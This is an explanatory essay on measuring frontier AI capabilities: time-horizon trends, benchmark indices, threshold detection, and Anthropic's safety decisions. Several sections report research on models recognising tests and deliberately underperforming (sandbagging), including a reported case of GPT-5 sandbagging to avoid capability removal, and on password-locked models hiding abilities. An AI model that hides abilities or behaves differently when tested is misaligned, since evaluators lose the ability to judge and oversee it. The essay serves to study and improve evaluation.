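In January 2026, the longest measured time horizon was about 5 hours. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra allowed for some acceleration and guessed 24 hours, with a one in five chance of more than about 40. Opus 4.6's result came out the next month, and Cotra raised the guess to over 100. In November, METR published an update with a new set of tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in this update, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra completed tasks that take a person about a working week,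 and horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. At that pace they grow tenfold in a year, compared with slightly less than fourfold on the older trend.

### Longer tasks and tasks of judgment

METR had been running out of tasks for most of the year. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the task set and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The new estimates generally fell within the old intervals. It left out 19 other models, in some cases because the developer had withdrawn them. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

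Longer tasks take a lot of work to calibrate. Timing four people on one 40-hour task takes 160 hours of skilled work, about a month for one person, and some of the four may fail. Long tasks are also hard to invent, because METR counts something as a long task only if it can't easily be split up. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems, for example, count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Cotra suspects that most software projects lasting months are bundles of tasks lasting a few weeks, and that the idea of a time horizon may stop making sense at that scale. A colleague of Cotra's has proposed measuring how long a large team would take instead.

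The full title of the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes tasks far longer than any in the earlier set. Faisal reports that most of the human completion times for these tasks are estimates, which METR had already found to be less accurate than timed attempts. The new horizons are therefore based on weaker data than the old ones, even though the test now has tasks hard enough for the models.

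METR also added tasks with no automatic check. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. In another, models scored philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring the arguments. Models had still improved at designing evaluations. A year earlier all of them had been "clearly below the bar", and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", though that rating evidently doesn't mean its evaluations were good enough to use.

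METR has only a few tasks that test judgment, so it can't fit a trend to them as it does for software tasks. METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that tasks of judgment are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". A person also has to read and score the result of each trial, whereas a program can score a thousand software runs at almost no cost.

This gap matters because most paid work has no automatic check either. METR found in earlier research that AI agents did much worse when people judged their work as a whole instead of running tests on it. In the week of the November update, OpenAI reported that its models did worse on tasks its own employees gave them than on METR's original tasks. Faisal also describes calculations by the investor Ramez Naam, who used data from inside two companies to put the 80% horizon on real work at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes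 at OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart would give figures 33 and 41 times as long. None of the reanalyses of METR's data changes the estimates by nearly that much, because they all use METR's tasks.

### Pooling many benchmarks

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* avoids dependence on one set of tasks by combining many benchmarks into a single scale. It also uses item-response theory, with whole benchmarks in place of individual questions. In the usual form of such a model, the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

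$$s_{mb} = \sigma\big(k_b(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty and $k_b$ how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones.

Models don't all have to take the same tests. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark, a newer one scores 88% on it and 50% on a hard one, and the newest scores 88% on the hard one. If $k_b$ is 1 for both benchmarks, a score of 88% puts a model 2 units above a benchmark's difficulty. The newest model is therefore 4 units above the oldest, though the two have not taken the same benchmark. The index can continue after a benchmark becomes too easy, as long as some models have taken both the old benchmark and its replacement.

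But the units of Epoch AI's index have no meaning outside it. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores the same. Nguyen and Fithian describe this as the trade-off between the two measures, since METR's can be read in hours but needs tasks that people have done, while Epoch AI's can include almost any benchmark but is harder to interpret. A reader can picture the difference between a one-hour task and a 12-hour task, but not a difference of a few points on the index.

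The index is still useful for measuring the speed of progress. Epoch AI studied four measures, including the index, and found that progress on several of them had clearly accelerated. The acceleration seemed to begin when developers released the first reasoning models in 2024. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check, because developers can't train models on them as easily.

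Anthropic keeps an internal version of the index, and METR used it in 2026 to investigate how much AI was accelerating the company's research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the published part of METR's findings. Between October 2025 and October 2026, capabilities at Anthropic rose about twice as fast on this index as in the previous twelve months.

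"Twice as fast" is a stronger claim than "better" because it assumes that a point represents the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale. Suppose three models released a year apart score 100, 110 and 130. The rate of progress has doubled from 10 points a year to 20. On another scale that ranks them in the same order but scores them 100, 110 and 120, the rate has not changed. The spacing on the index depends on the logistic formula and the benchmarks included, just as the spacing on METR's chart depends on the assumption that difficulty rises evenly with the time tasks take humans. METR's investigators also used other evidence, but the published report leaves out most of what they found most informative.

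## Systems that recognise a test or hold back

The measures described so far, from a success rate on ten tasks to Epoch AI's index, assume that testing a system doesn't change how it performs. This may not hold for a language model, which computes its answer from the text it receives. If that text contains signs of a test, the model may answer differently. A light bulb, by contrast, burns the same way on a test bench as in a kitchen, so a factory can test a sample and infer how long the rest will last.

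Suppose a model can solve 80% of a set of tasks but solves only 20% when the text looks like a test. A thousand test trials would put its success rate at about 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 17.5% to 22.5%. That interval accurately describes how the model performs under test, but the model's success rate in ordinary use would be about 60 points higher.

If a system holds back during tests, running more trials doesn't correct the result, because the same policy affects every trial. Repeated tests failed to expose Asimov's hidden robot for the same reason. In the extreme case, the policy determines every result, so the correlation $\rho$ in Kaur's design effect, $1+(m-1)\rho$, is 1, and 1,000 trials count as one.

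An evaluator can calculate what this does to a null result. Let $h$ be the probability that a model with the ability would hold back throughout the test, and $p$ its success rate if it tries. The probability that such a model has no successes in $n$ trials is

$$P(\text{no successes}) = h + (1-h)(1-p)^n$$

A model without the ability never succeeds, so a null result multiplies the odds that the ability is absent by 1 divided by this probability. If $h$ is 10% and $p$ is 50%, ten failed trials multiply the odds by 9.9 and a thousand multiply them by 10. The factor can't exceed $1/h$, however many trials the evaluator runs.

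Repeating the test helps if the model recognises only some of the trials as tests. If it holds back in 90% of trials, independently each time, and succeeds in half of the others, its overall success rate is 5%. A hundred trials then have a 99.4% chance of producing at least one success.

*Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) describes a case in which a single policy produced many of a model's answers. When researchers told Llama-3-8B, a small model, to underperform on a multiple-choice test, it chose option E or F 58% of the time. Its score therefore depended heavily on the positions of the right answers, and more questions of the same kind would mostly have measured that policy again.

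### Three explanations for a low score

A model may score low because it can't do the tasks, because it had a poor prompt, too few tokens or the wrong tools, or because it is sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below its ability. All three can produce the same score. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), an observer who sees only a model's actions would find it hard to tell conclusively whether a poor performance was intentional.

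*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) calls a capability hidden from someone if a reasonable prompt would bring it out but that person doesn't know such a prompt. Asking a model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but giving it a French-English dictionary is not, because the prompt would supply the ability.

A test can miss an ability that nobody hid on purpose. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. A developer could also deliberately hide an ability from auditors, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' high emissions.

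To tell sandbagging from inability, evaluators can keep the questions the same and change what a high score appears to lead to. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes such an experiment with harmless questions. The model receives each question either alone or with a note presenting it as part of an evaluation of dangerous capabilities. If the model does reliably worse with the note, the difficulty of the questions can't be the reason.

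*Propensities Please* points out that sandbagging is hard to detect when nobody knows what the model can do. This design avoids that problem by using the plain condition as a baseline, but it can't provide a baseline for an ability that the model never shows.

### How often models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is, or may be, in a test. Researchers measure it by reading what the model writes as it reasons, or by examining its activations, which are the numbers it computes while producing an answer.

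The highest recent rates of test awareness come from models' written reasoning. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, ran a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra in six environments designed to reveal deception or sabotage. OpenAI reports that the model's reasoning expressed awareness of a test in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At the highest setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Because of these high rates, and because it had only three days for its tests, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

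Models show evaluation awareness less often when the test is closer to ordinary work. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models and had newer models redo the last turn of each conversation with simulated tools. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original conversations. The gap may be because the simulation looks artificial, or because the original conversations came from a mix of other models that mention tests less often. OpenAI puts more weight on a direct comparison, in which a judge model saw Astra's version and the original together and took Astra's for the real one 42.6% of the time. If the judge could not tell them apart, the figure would be 50%.

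A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for signs of this inside six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They used 16 pairs of prompts, telling the model in one prompt of each pair that it was talking to a real user and in the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They used the average difference in activations between the two kinds of prompt as a scale on which they could place any other prompt.

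They then tried the scale on questions from an honesty benchmark and messages from real conversations. At the best stage of each model's computation, the scale ranked a random benchmark question as more test-like than a random real message over 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But benchmark questions also differ from real messages in style and subject, so the scale may partly measure those differences.

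The same models seldom mentioned a test. A judge model found no sign of test awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's 3,000 outputs, and a prompt's position on the internal scale barely predicted whether the model would mention a test. But mentions became more common when Heidari and colleagues shifted the activations of three models towards the test-like end of that scale, so the internal signal can affect what a model writes.

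Anthropic's findings also suggest that a model's written reasoning does not reveal every case of evaluation awareness. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model had significant rates of evaluation awareness, which it did not always put into words. *Evaluation Awareness*, a web page summarising earlier findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports internal signs of this awareness in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests.

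None of these figures measures the share of capability scores that are too low. A model that recognises a test may not hold back, just as most students try harder when they know they are sitting an exam. A test of honesty loses much of its value if the model recognises it, but a mathematics test loses value only if recognition changes the answers. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that models underperformed more when researchers deliberately heightened their awareness of evaluation. Programming was an exception, because models wrote in their reasoning that they intended to underperform but still produced correct code.

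There is little evidence that models sandbag, or deliberately underperform, without being told to. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 sandbagged during evaluations to avoid having capabilities removed, so that it could better achieve a long-term goal. A few months later, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found no evidence of spontaneous sandbagging, only that models could sometimes do it when prompted (summarised by the law firm CMS in *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?*, 2026). The two findings are compatible if "spontaneous" excludes tests that give the model a strong goal. Apollo Research found that goals in the instructions significantly influenced how deceptively GPT-5 behaved.

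### Models trained to hide an ability

Because there are so few natural cases, researchers make their own. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models with about 7 billion parameters to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the hidden abilities without the password, mainly by fine-tuning the models on correct demonstrations. These abilities included writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining mistakes in code and answering multiple-choice questions.

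For tasks with long answers, such as code and mathematics, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. One worked solution can't teach a model to program, so such a large improvement is strong evidence that the model already had the ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single letter carries much less information than a full solution. Fine-tuning on one hidden subject usually restored performance on the others too, even when each had its own password, but fine-tuning on a subject that the model had never hidden did little.

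When the demonstrations came from an older model that was often wrong, the locked model surpassed that older model but often stayed far below its own hidden ability, no matter how many examples it received. When the task was to explain mistakes in code, even fine-tuning on the reference answers left the model far below its hidden ability. Greenblatt and colleagues think this happened because reinforcement learning had raised that ability above what fine-tuning on those answers could reach.

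Reinforcement learning needs only a way to check answers, not demonstrations. The model produces many attempts, and training reinforces the successful ones. This recovered most of the coding ability but worked much less well on mathematics. There, the locked model imitated a weak model that hardly ever solved a problem, so training had almost nothing to reinforce. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that reinforcement learning failed to recover an ability from strongly locked models, while supervised examples recovered it quickly.

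Abilities that nobody can demonstrate are the hardest for evaluators to test. Barnett and Thiergart argue that fine-tuning can't reliably bring out a model's skill at finding new types of security flaw, because evaluators have no examples of undiscovered flaws to train it on.

Evaluators can also intervene without retraining the model. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, locked three small models in four ways and edited their activations while they answered science questions. They measured recovery as

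$$R = \frac{\text{accuracy with the edit} - \text{locked accuracy}}{\text{honest accuracy} - \text{locked accuracy}}$$

If a model scores 90% when honest, 10% when locked and 87% with the edit, $R$ is about 96%. The median $R$ was also about 96% across 33 runs with three of the locks, and the edit recovered the ability in 28 of those runs. The edit failed on the fourth lock, but a second method restored the full ability in all three models. To calculate the first edit, Tan and colleagues compared each model's honest and locked states on 40 questions. An evaluator usually couldn't put an unfamiliar model into its honest state to make this comparison.

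### Finding the models that underperform

In all of these experiments, the researchers knew that the model was hiding something. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether evaluators can detect this without being told. One team trained five models, two of which underperformed on some evaluations. The other three were harmless, but two of them had odd habits that might attract suspicion. A second team of three or four people had to work out which models were sandbagging. They had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine activations, then another 80 in which they could also train the models.

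After the first phase, the team had judged one of the five models correctly. It was more than 90% confident that each harmless model was sandbagging, and it wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two sandbaggers. After the second phase, it had judged two correctly. Training had exposed Cedar as a sandbagger and cleared one harmless model, but the team had dropped its correct suspicion of the other sandbagger.

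Five models are too few to measure the team's accuracy well. Someone flipping a coin for each model would get one or none right 19% of the time, so the first result doesn't show that the team's methods were worse than guessing. But a team with a 90% chance of being right about each model would do that badly in fewer than one game in 2,000.

Removing sandbagging was easier than detecting it. Training on a single correct demonstration of a task restored the sandbaggers' full performance on it. The team ran out of time to try this on the only task where the second sandbagger held back, but later analysis suggested that it would have worked. However, the same training sometimes raised the scores of harmless models, so a rise did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

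Someone deciding whether to trust a model needs that proof, but an evaluator who only wants to know what the model can do can report the higher score without it. Taylor and colleagues recommend that, for now, developers train models on the tasks they are testing, to remove any sandbagging. Training on tasks where the models had not held back didn't work, which agrees with what Greenblatt and colleagues found, and neither did training the models not to refuse.

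### Whether trained models are good stand-ins

On one reading, these experiments show that fine-tuning makes concealment hard to sustain wherever evaluators have good demonstrations. *an empirical study of methods for sfting opaque reasoning* also reports difficulty training models whose concealment survived even weak retraining. There is also reason to expect the same of a model that conceals an ability without being trained to, because demonstrations supply the correct answers, so fine-tuning on them doesn't depend on the model's own attempts the way reinforcement learning does.

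Critics of this reading can object that a model trained to hide an ability is a poor stand-in for one that does so by itself. Natural concealment might depend on context in much more complicated ways than a password lock, which can be a simple rule. Greenblatt and colleagues also trained their models to be good at the hidden tasks, which may have made those abilities easier to recover. Most of their models learned the ability before the lock. In a toy task, unlocking tiny models that had learned both together took two to four times as much data, though still a small amount.

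Taylor and colleagues warn that models that sandbag because of their own goals may be harder to restore to full performance than password-locked models. But they might be easier to detect if they reason about their strategy in writing.

A method can also work on a stand-in model for a reason that may not apply to other models. In *an empirical study of methods for sfting opaque reasoning*, some models underperformed because their instructions told them to. Retraining restored their performance by weakening their general tendency to follow instructions, so it might have no effect on a model that held back for some other reason.

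The choice between these readings affects how strongly a null result can count as evidence that an ability is absent. Suppose evaluators think there is a 10% chance that a capable model would hold back, and their fine-tuning exposes 95% of locked models. If fine-tuning works equally well on models that hide abilities on their own, $h$ falls to 0.5%, and a null result after fine-tuning can multiply the odds that the ability is absent by up to 200. If it exposes only half of those models, $h$ is 5% and the limit is 20. To find out which figure is closer to the truth, researchers would need a collection of models that hide abilities on their own, and AISI had found no evidence of any such model by December 2025.

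## Retesting, thresholds and the case for a single test

AISI's finding covers the models that existed in December 2025, and developers have released many more since. New models are only one reason that any verdict on what AI systems can do goes out of date.

Changing only the scaffold nearly doubled Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench. Evaluators can also learn more before their first verdict is public. On 9 November, METR (2026) published observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 that dated from 23 September. By the time it published them, METR had spent weeks inside Anthropic and published a fuller report, to which it referred readers.

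A test can also become too easy. When FrontierMath's hardest tier opened in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. According to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, a September 2026 article by the Chinese news site QbitAI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of the tier. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, declared it saturated, meaning scores are now too high to tell the best models apart. In the logistic model described earlier, a gain in capability that raises a score from 50% to 88% would raise a score of 97.6% only to 99.7%, which is about one more correct answer on a test of 50 problems.

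Saturation is a bigger problem for safety tests, because evaluators use them to argue that a model can't do something dangerous. Once models pass, evaluators can no longer make that argument and need a harder test. AI Engineer's summary of a talk by METR's Joel Becker points out that if models keep improving, evaluators may not have time between evaluations to build and check tasks that are long enough.

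METR has had both a result and the method behind it go out of date. In 2025 it ran an experiment that decided at random whether experienced software developers could use AI on each task, and found that AI tools slowed them down. When METR repeated the experiment, some developers held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, and some of the keenest AI users probably didn't take part. METR (2026) concluded that its new estimate of how much AI sped developers up was probably too low. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, may have contributed, but METR mainly blamed developers' higher expectations of AI. The bias will therefore grow as the tools improve.

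### How a threshold can pass unnoticed

A threshold is a level of capability at which a developer or regulator has said further safeguards are required. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models how long evaluators might take to notice that a system has crossed one.

They place danger on a single scale. The system's true level, $y_t$, rises over time, and evaluators estimate it by the highest level that their tests have detected. The sensitivity $r(y)$ describes how good the tests are at detecting danger at level $y$. The probability that evaluators have still not noticed the crossing of a threshold $y^*$ when the system reaches $y_t$ is

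$$P(\text{missed}) = \exp\left(-\int_{y^*}^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right)$$

The integral adds up the sensitivity of all the tests between the threshold and the system's current level. If the sensitivity is 2 throughout, there is a 14% chance that evaluators have missed the crossing by the time the system is one level past the threshold. If the sensitivity is 0.5, the chance is 61%.

In Bova and colleagues' example, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is at 5, and the system rises one level per unit of time. The table's values come from their formula, with sensitivities of 2 for strong tests and 0.5 for weak ones. These sensitivities reproduce their published results.

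| Tests | Chance of never noticing | Average delay when noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Strong at every level | under 0.01% | 0.5 |
| Weak at every level | 8% | 1.6 |
| Strong up to level 6, almost none above (0.1) | 9% | 0.5 |
| Weak up to level 6, almost none above | 41% | 1.3 |
| Almost none up to level 6, strong above | 0.03% | 1.4 |
| Almost none up to level 6, weak above | 12% | 2.2 |

Weak tests do fairly well if they cover every level, because a system that keeps improving gives them more chances to detect it. When testing nearly stops above level 6, the chance that evaluators never notice a threshold crossing rises from 8% to 41%. The average delay in noticing falls from 1.6 to 1.3, but only because many crossings that evaluators would have noticed late now go unnoticed.

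Moving the threshold into the untested range is even worse. With a threshold at level 8 and a sensitivity of 0.1 above level 6, evaluators miss the crossing 82% of the time, however good their tests are at lower levels.

Testing mainly for the most dangerous levels leaves evaluators unprepared for a system that reaches a lower threshold. With almost no tests below level 6, a system that has just reached the threshold at level 5 would appear, on average, to be at about level 1. With strong tests at every level, it would appear to be at 4.5. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing testing effort between tests near the level of current systems and tests for more severe dangers.

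The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the sensitivity of real tests on such a scale. The model also assumes that there are no false alarms and that a test gives the same result until the system changes, so that running it again would reveal nothing. Real results vary, so repetition is more useful than the model implies. The delays are for continuous testing. If evaluators test at fixed intervals instead, the system will on average cross the threshold halfway between two tests, which adds half an interval to the delay.

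### What the rules require

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets thresholds for the company's models. The October 2024 version required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective training compute, or after six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. According to *Section 2*, a web summary of the tests on Claude Mythos Preview, the version adopted in February 2026 puts less weight on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on the overall level of risk. Anthropic must publish regular Risk Reports covering all its models. When it releases a model that is "significantly more capable", it must also explain how the model affects the last report.

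The new policy gives Anthropic more room for judgment, which it needs because Mythos Preview had saturated many of the tests. The policy also makes verdicts harder to compare. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records that the company revised its thresholds for AI research and for novel weapons between its previous Risk Report and the one for August. Two reports can therefore both conclude that a model has not crossed a threshold while defining that threshold differently.

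Anthropic's elicitation work includes testing versions of a model that are less likely to refuse. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports how well a variant with reduced safety training could run a simulated covert influence campaign.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most advanced models. It lists large enough samples and repeated runs under varied conditions as ways to make an evaluation rigorous, but does not set a number of trials. Elicitation has to match what realistic misusers could achieve. Developers must also leave a safety margin for abilities that the evaluation missed or that the model gains later. They normally have to update their report on their most capable models at least every six months, and sooner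 if something undermines its conclusions. At the pace METR reported in November 2026, time horizons more than triple in six months.

An earlier draft of the code also required developers to compare a model's risk with and without its safeguards. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that each result can mislead without the other. A model that refuses every dangerous request may still be dangerous if someone who steals it can train it to stop refusing. Another model may never refuse but be harmless for now because it lacks dangerous capabilities.

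### Anthropic's decision on novel weapons

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It said the same of Mythos 5.1, with some uncertainty, and in November 2026 it decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold either.

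Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main evidence in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the system card. Teams used the model to work on two research scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the virus scenario said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still exaggerated how original its ideas were and cited research of little relevance.

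Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends treating a safety evaluation like any other experiment, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims the measurement supports. Here, graders estimated the 15 days, and the 13 out of 16 comes from participants' opinions of their own work. Even if those opinions are accurate, 13 out of 16 is compatible with a true share anywhere from 54% to 96%. These results support the claim that the model saves skilled people a lot of time. The feasibility scores are better evidence on whether it can replace a rare expert, and they favour Anthropic's conclusion.

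Mowshowitz agrees that the model is below CB-2, but asks what result would have put it above. Without an answer, each new model can score a little higher than the last and still be judged "not yet" over the threshold. Mowshowitz expects that someone will one day find a way around the models' weaknesses, and is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance." In Bova and colleagues' model, evaluators who have few tests beyond a threshold are likely to miss when it is crossed, which makes this worry reasonable.

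An article on gentic.news argues that gaps in measurement make evaluators more likely to conclude that a threshold has not been crossed, and proposes intermediate warning levels. A warning level would at least make evaluators act on weaker evidence than they need for the final threshold.

Anthropic added safeguards anyway, to limit the harm a wrong verdict could do. It launched Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 for the general public, with almost all biology questions blocked, which hindered ordinary biologists. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company cut the number of blocks by about 85% in August 2026 because so many of them stopped harmless questions. It kept them for fields such as virology and toxicology.

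### Evidence from inside a company

Another of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. The company watches for AI to cause a sustained doubling in the pace of development. No set of tasks can directly show whether this has happened, because it depends on how the company's researchers use the model.

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a team equal to about two and a half full-time staff interviewed some 15 Anthropic employees over eleven weeks and studied data on computing, staffing and the use of AI, along with benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the speed-up on Anthropic's internal index at 1.9 times the earlier pace (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

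The 1.9 figure comes from benchmarks, but the other evidence helped METR explain it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Running more benchmark trials could not have shown either conclusion.

These figures fall on both sides of the threshold of 2. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, its contribution is about 1.7 at a pace of 1.9 and about 2.4 at the top of the interval.

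In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the same document. METR calculated from one of its indicators that the factor was 1.97. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic decided in November that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed that threshold, but Mowshowitz disagreed.

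Much of this dispute is about the burden of proof. The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 includes 2, so Anthropic can truthfully say that the evidence does not show a doubling, and a critic can reply just as truthfully that it does not rule one out. A rule specifying in advance whether a doubling had to be shown or ruled out would have settled the question.

This kind of evidence has its own weaknesses. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic report for relying on a small staff survey with loosely worded questions, partly because people are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. The November assessment is also hard for outsiders to check, because Anthropic removed much of the evidence, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers.

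### The case for a single test

A developer either releases a model or doesn't, so somebody has to turn a range of estimates into a yes or a no. Defenders of single tests can fairly say that a clear pass mark makes this easier, and that "overall judgment" gives a company under commercial pressure too much freedom. But a clear threshold doesn't require a single test, because it can be applied to a confidence interval. Under a cautious rule, the developer would add safeguards as soon as the interval's upper limit reached the threshold. Under a permissive rule, it would wait until the lower limit did. With METR's interval and a threshold of 2, only the cautious rule would require safeguards.

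A fixed test also lets evaluators compare models. If they change the questions for every model, a higher score may mean a better model or easier questions. Epoch AI studied whether progress had accelerated and found that its main limitation was a shortage of benchmarks covering a long enough series of models. Taylor (2026), who runs an AI company, argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* for public, standardised tests that anyone can interpret.

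Fixed tests become saturated, and developers can train on public ones, deliberately or not. Evaluators can keep most of the benefit of a fixed test by running the old and new tests on several of the same models before retiring the old one. Epoch AI's index connects benchmarks of different difficulty this way. Evaluators can also publish a sample of the questions and keep the rest private. The first method requires older models to remain available, and the second requires someone to guard the private questions.

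One quick test can sometimes rule out a much harder ability. If a task can't be done without a certain step, the success rate on the whole task can't be higher than the success rate on that step:

$$P(\text{whole task}) \le P(\text{necessary step})$$

A robot that can't pick up a shirt can't load a washing machine by hand. If it fails to pick up a shirt in 300 independent trials, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on its success rate at that step, and the same bound applies to loading the machine. The evaluator can establish this without running the full loading task.

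This is an advantage, and Anthropic reasons in a similar way about weapons. Its system card for Opus 5.5 says that the model did not improve on several weaknesses that had disqualified Mythos 5.1 from CB-2. The argument works only if the step is necessary. The robot might tip the whole basket into the machine, and a model that is bad at judging which ideas are new might work with a biologist who is good at it. That model still couldn't replace the biologist, which is what CB-2 is about, but it could greatly help a team that already has one. Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups. The failure also has to be genuine, so the usual doubts about elicitation and sandbagging apply to the easy step too.

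Evaluation also takes a lot of time and labor. METR (2026) had ten working days of access to Mythos 5.1 for its assessment. It ran only a few evaluations of its own and relied mainly on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview. The later study inside the company took about 27 weeks of one person's work, and the biology trial with novices lasted eight weeks. MCNAIR reviewed the CB-2 decision for Mythos 5.1 and noted that the decision depended heavily on evaluations that need a lot of human work.

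Evaluators can save money by running a cheap test on every version and a full study only when the cheap result changes. But the cheap test has to be sensitive near the threshold, or it will never trigger the full study. Evaluators can also spread the cost by assessing each company periodically instead of concentrating on single models, as METR (2025) proposed in its plans for 2026.

Part of this objection has no answer. If a company will decide in two weeks and the right study takes eight, it will decide without the study. The most evaluators can do is report how wide the uncertainty is, so the company can choose its safeguards with that in mind.

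### Too many chances to be wrong

Repeated testing creates an error of its own. Suppose each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, meaning that it indicates a dangerous capability which the model lacks. If an evaluator runs 20 independent tests on a harmless model, the probability of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 64\%$$

If METR had compared two equally capable models on each of the 212 benchmarks, with the same 5% chance of error, it should have expected about 11 significant differences through luck alone.

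The Bonferroni correction described earlier would allow each test a false-alarm rate of only 0.25%. But a stricter test also misses more real capabilities, and for a dangerous capability that may be the worse mistake. Evaluators can instead follow every alarm with a second, independent test on new tasks. The chance of two false alarms in a row is 0.25% for a given test, so the chance of this happening at least once across all 20 tests falls to about 5%. However, if each test detects a real capability 90% of the time, both will detect it only 81% of the time. Where a miss would be disastrous, the evaluator can add temporary safeguards at the first alarm and remove them if the second test raises no alarm.

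Repeating a test can also give false reassurance. A system with a true success rate of 5% has about a 5% chance of failing 59 times in a row and so passing the test for absence described earlier. If a developer changes a minor setting and starts again after each unwelcome result, the chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts is 63%. A report that mentions only the last attempt would look like good evidence of safety.

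Choosing when to stop testing has a similar effect. Suppose a new model is exactly as good as an old one, and one of them wins each task. After ten tasks, the new model will be ahead 38% of the time. If the evaluator checks after every task and stops as soon as the new model is ahead, it will "win" within ten tasks 75% of the time and within a hundred tasks 92% of the time, even though every result is genuine.

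The remedy is to choose the tests, the number of trials and the stopping rule before seeing any results, and to report every test run. Sequential tests, described earlier, already account for repeated looks at the results.

The same discipline is necessary when one set of data can be analysed in many ways. Depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x, and including models from other companies gave 1.4x. METR published the whole range. Someone who had chosen an analysis after seeing the results could have reported that Anthropic had barely sped up or that its pace had nearly tripled.
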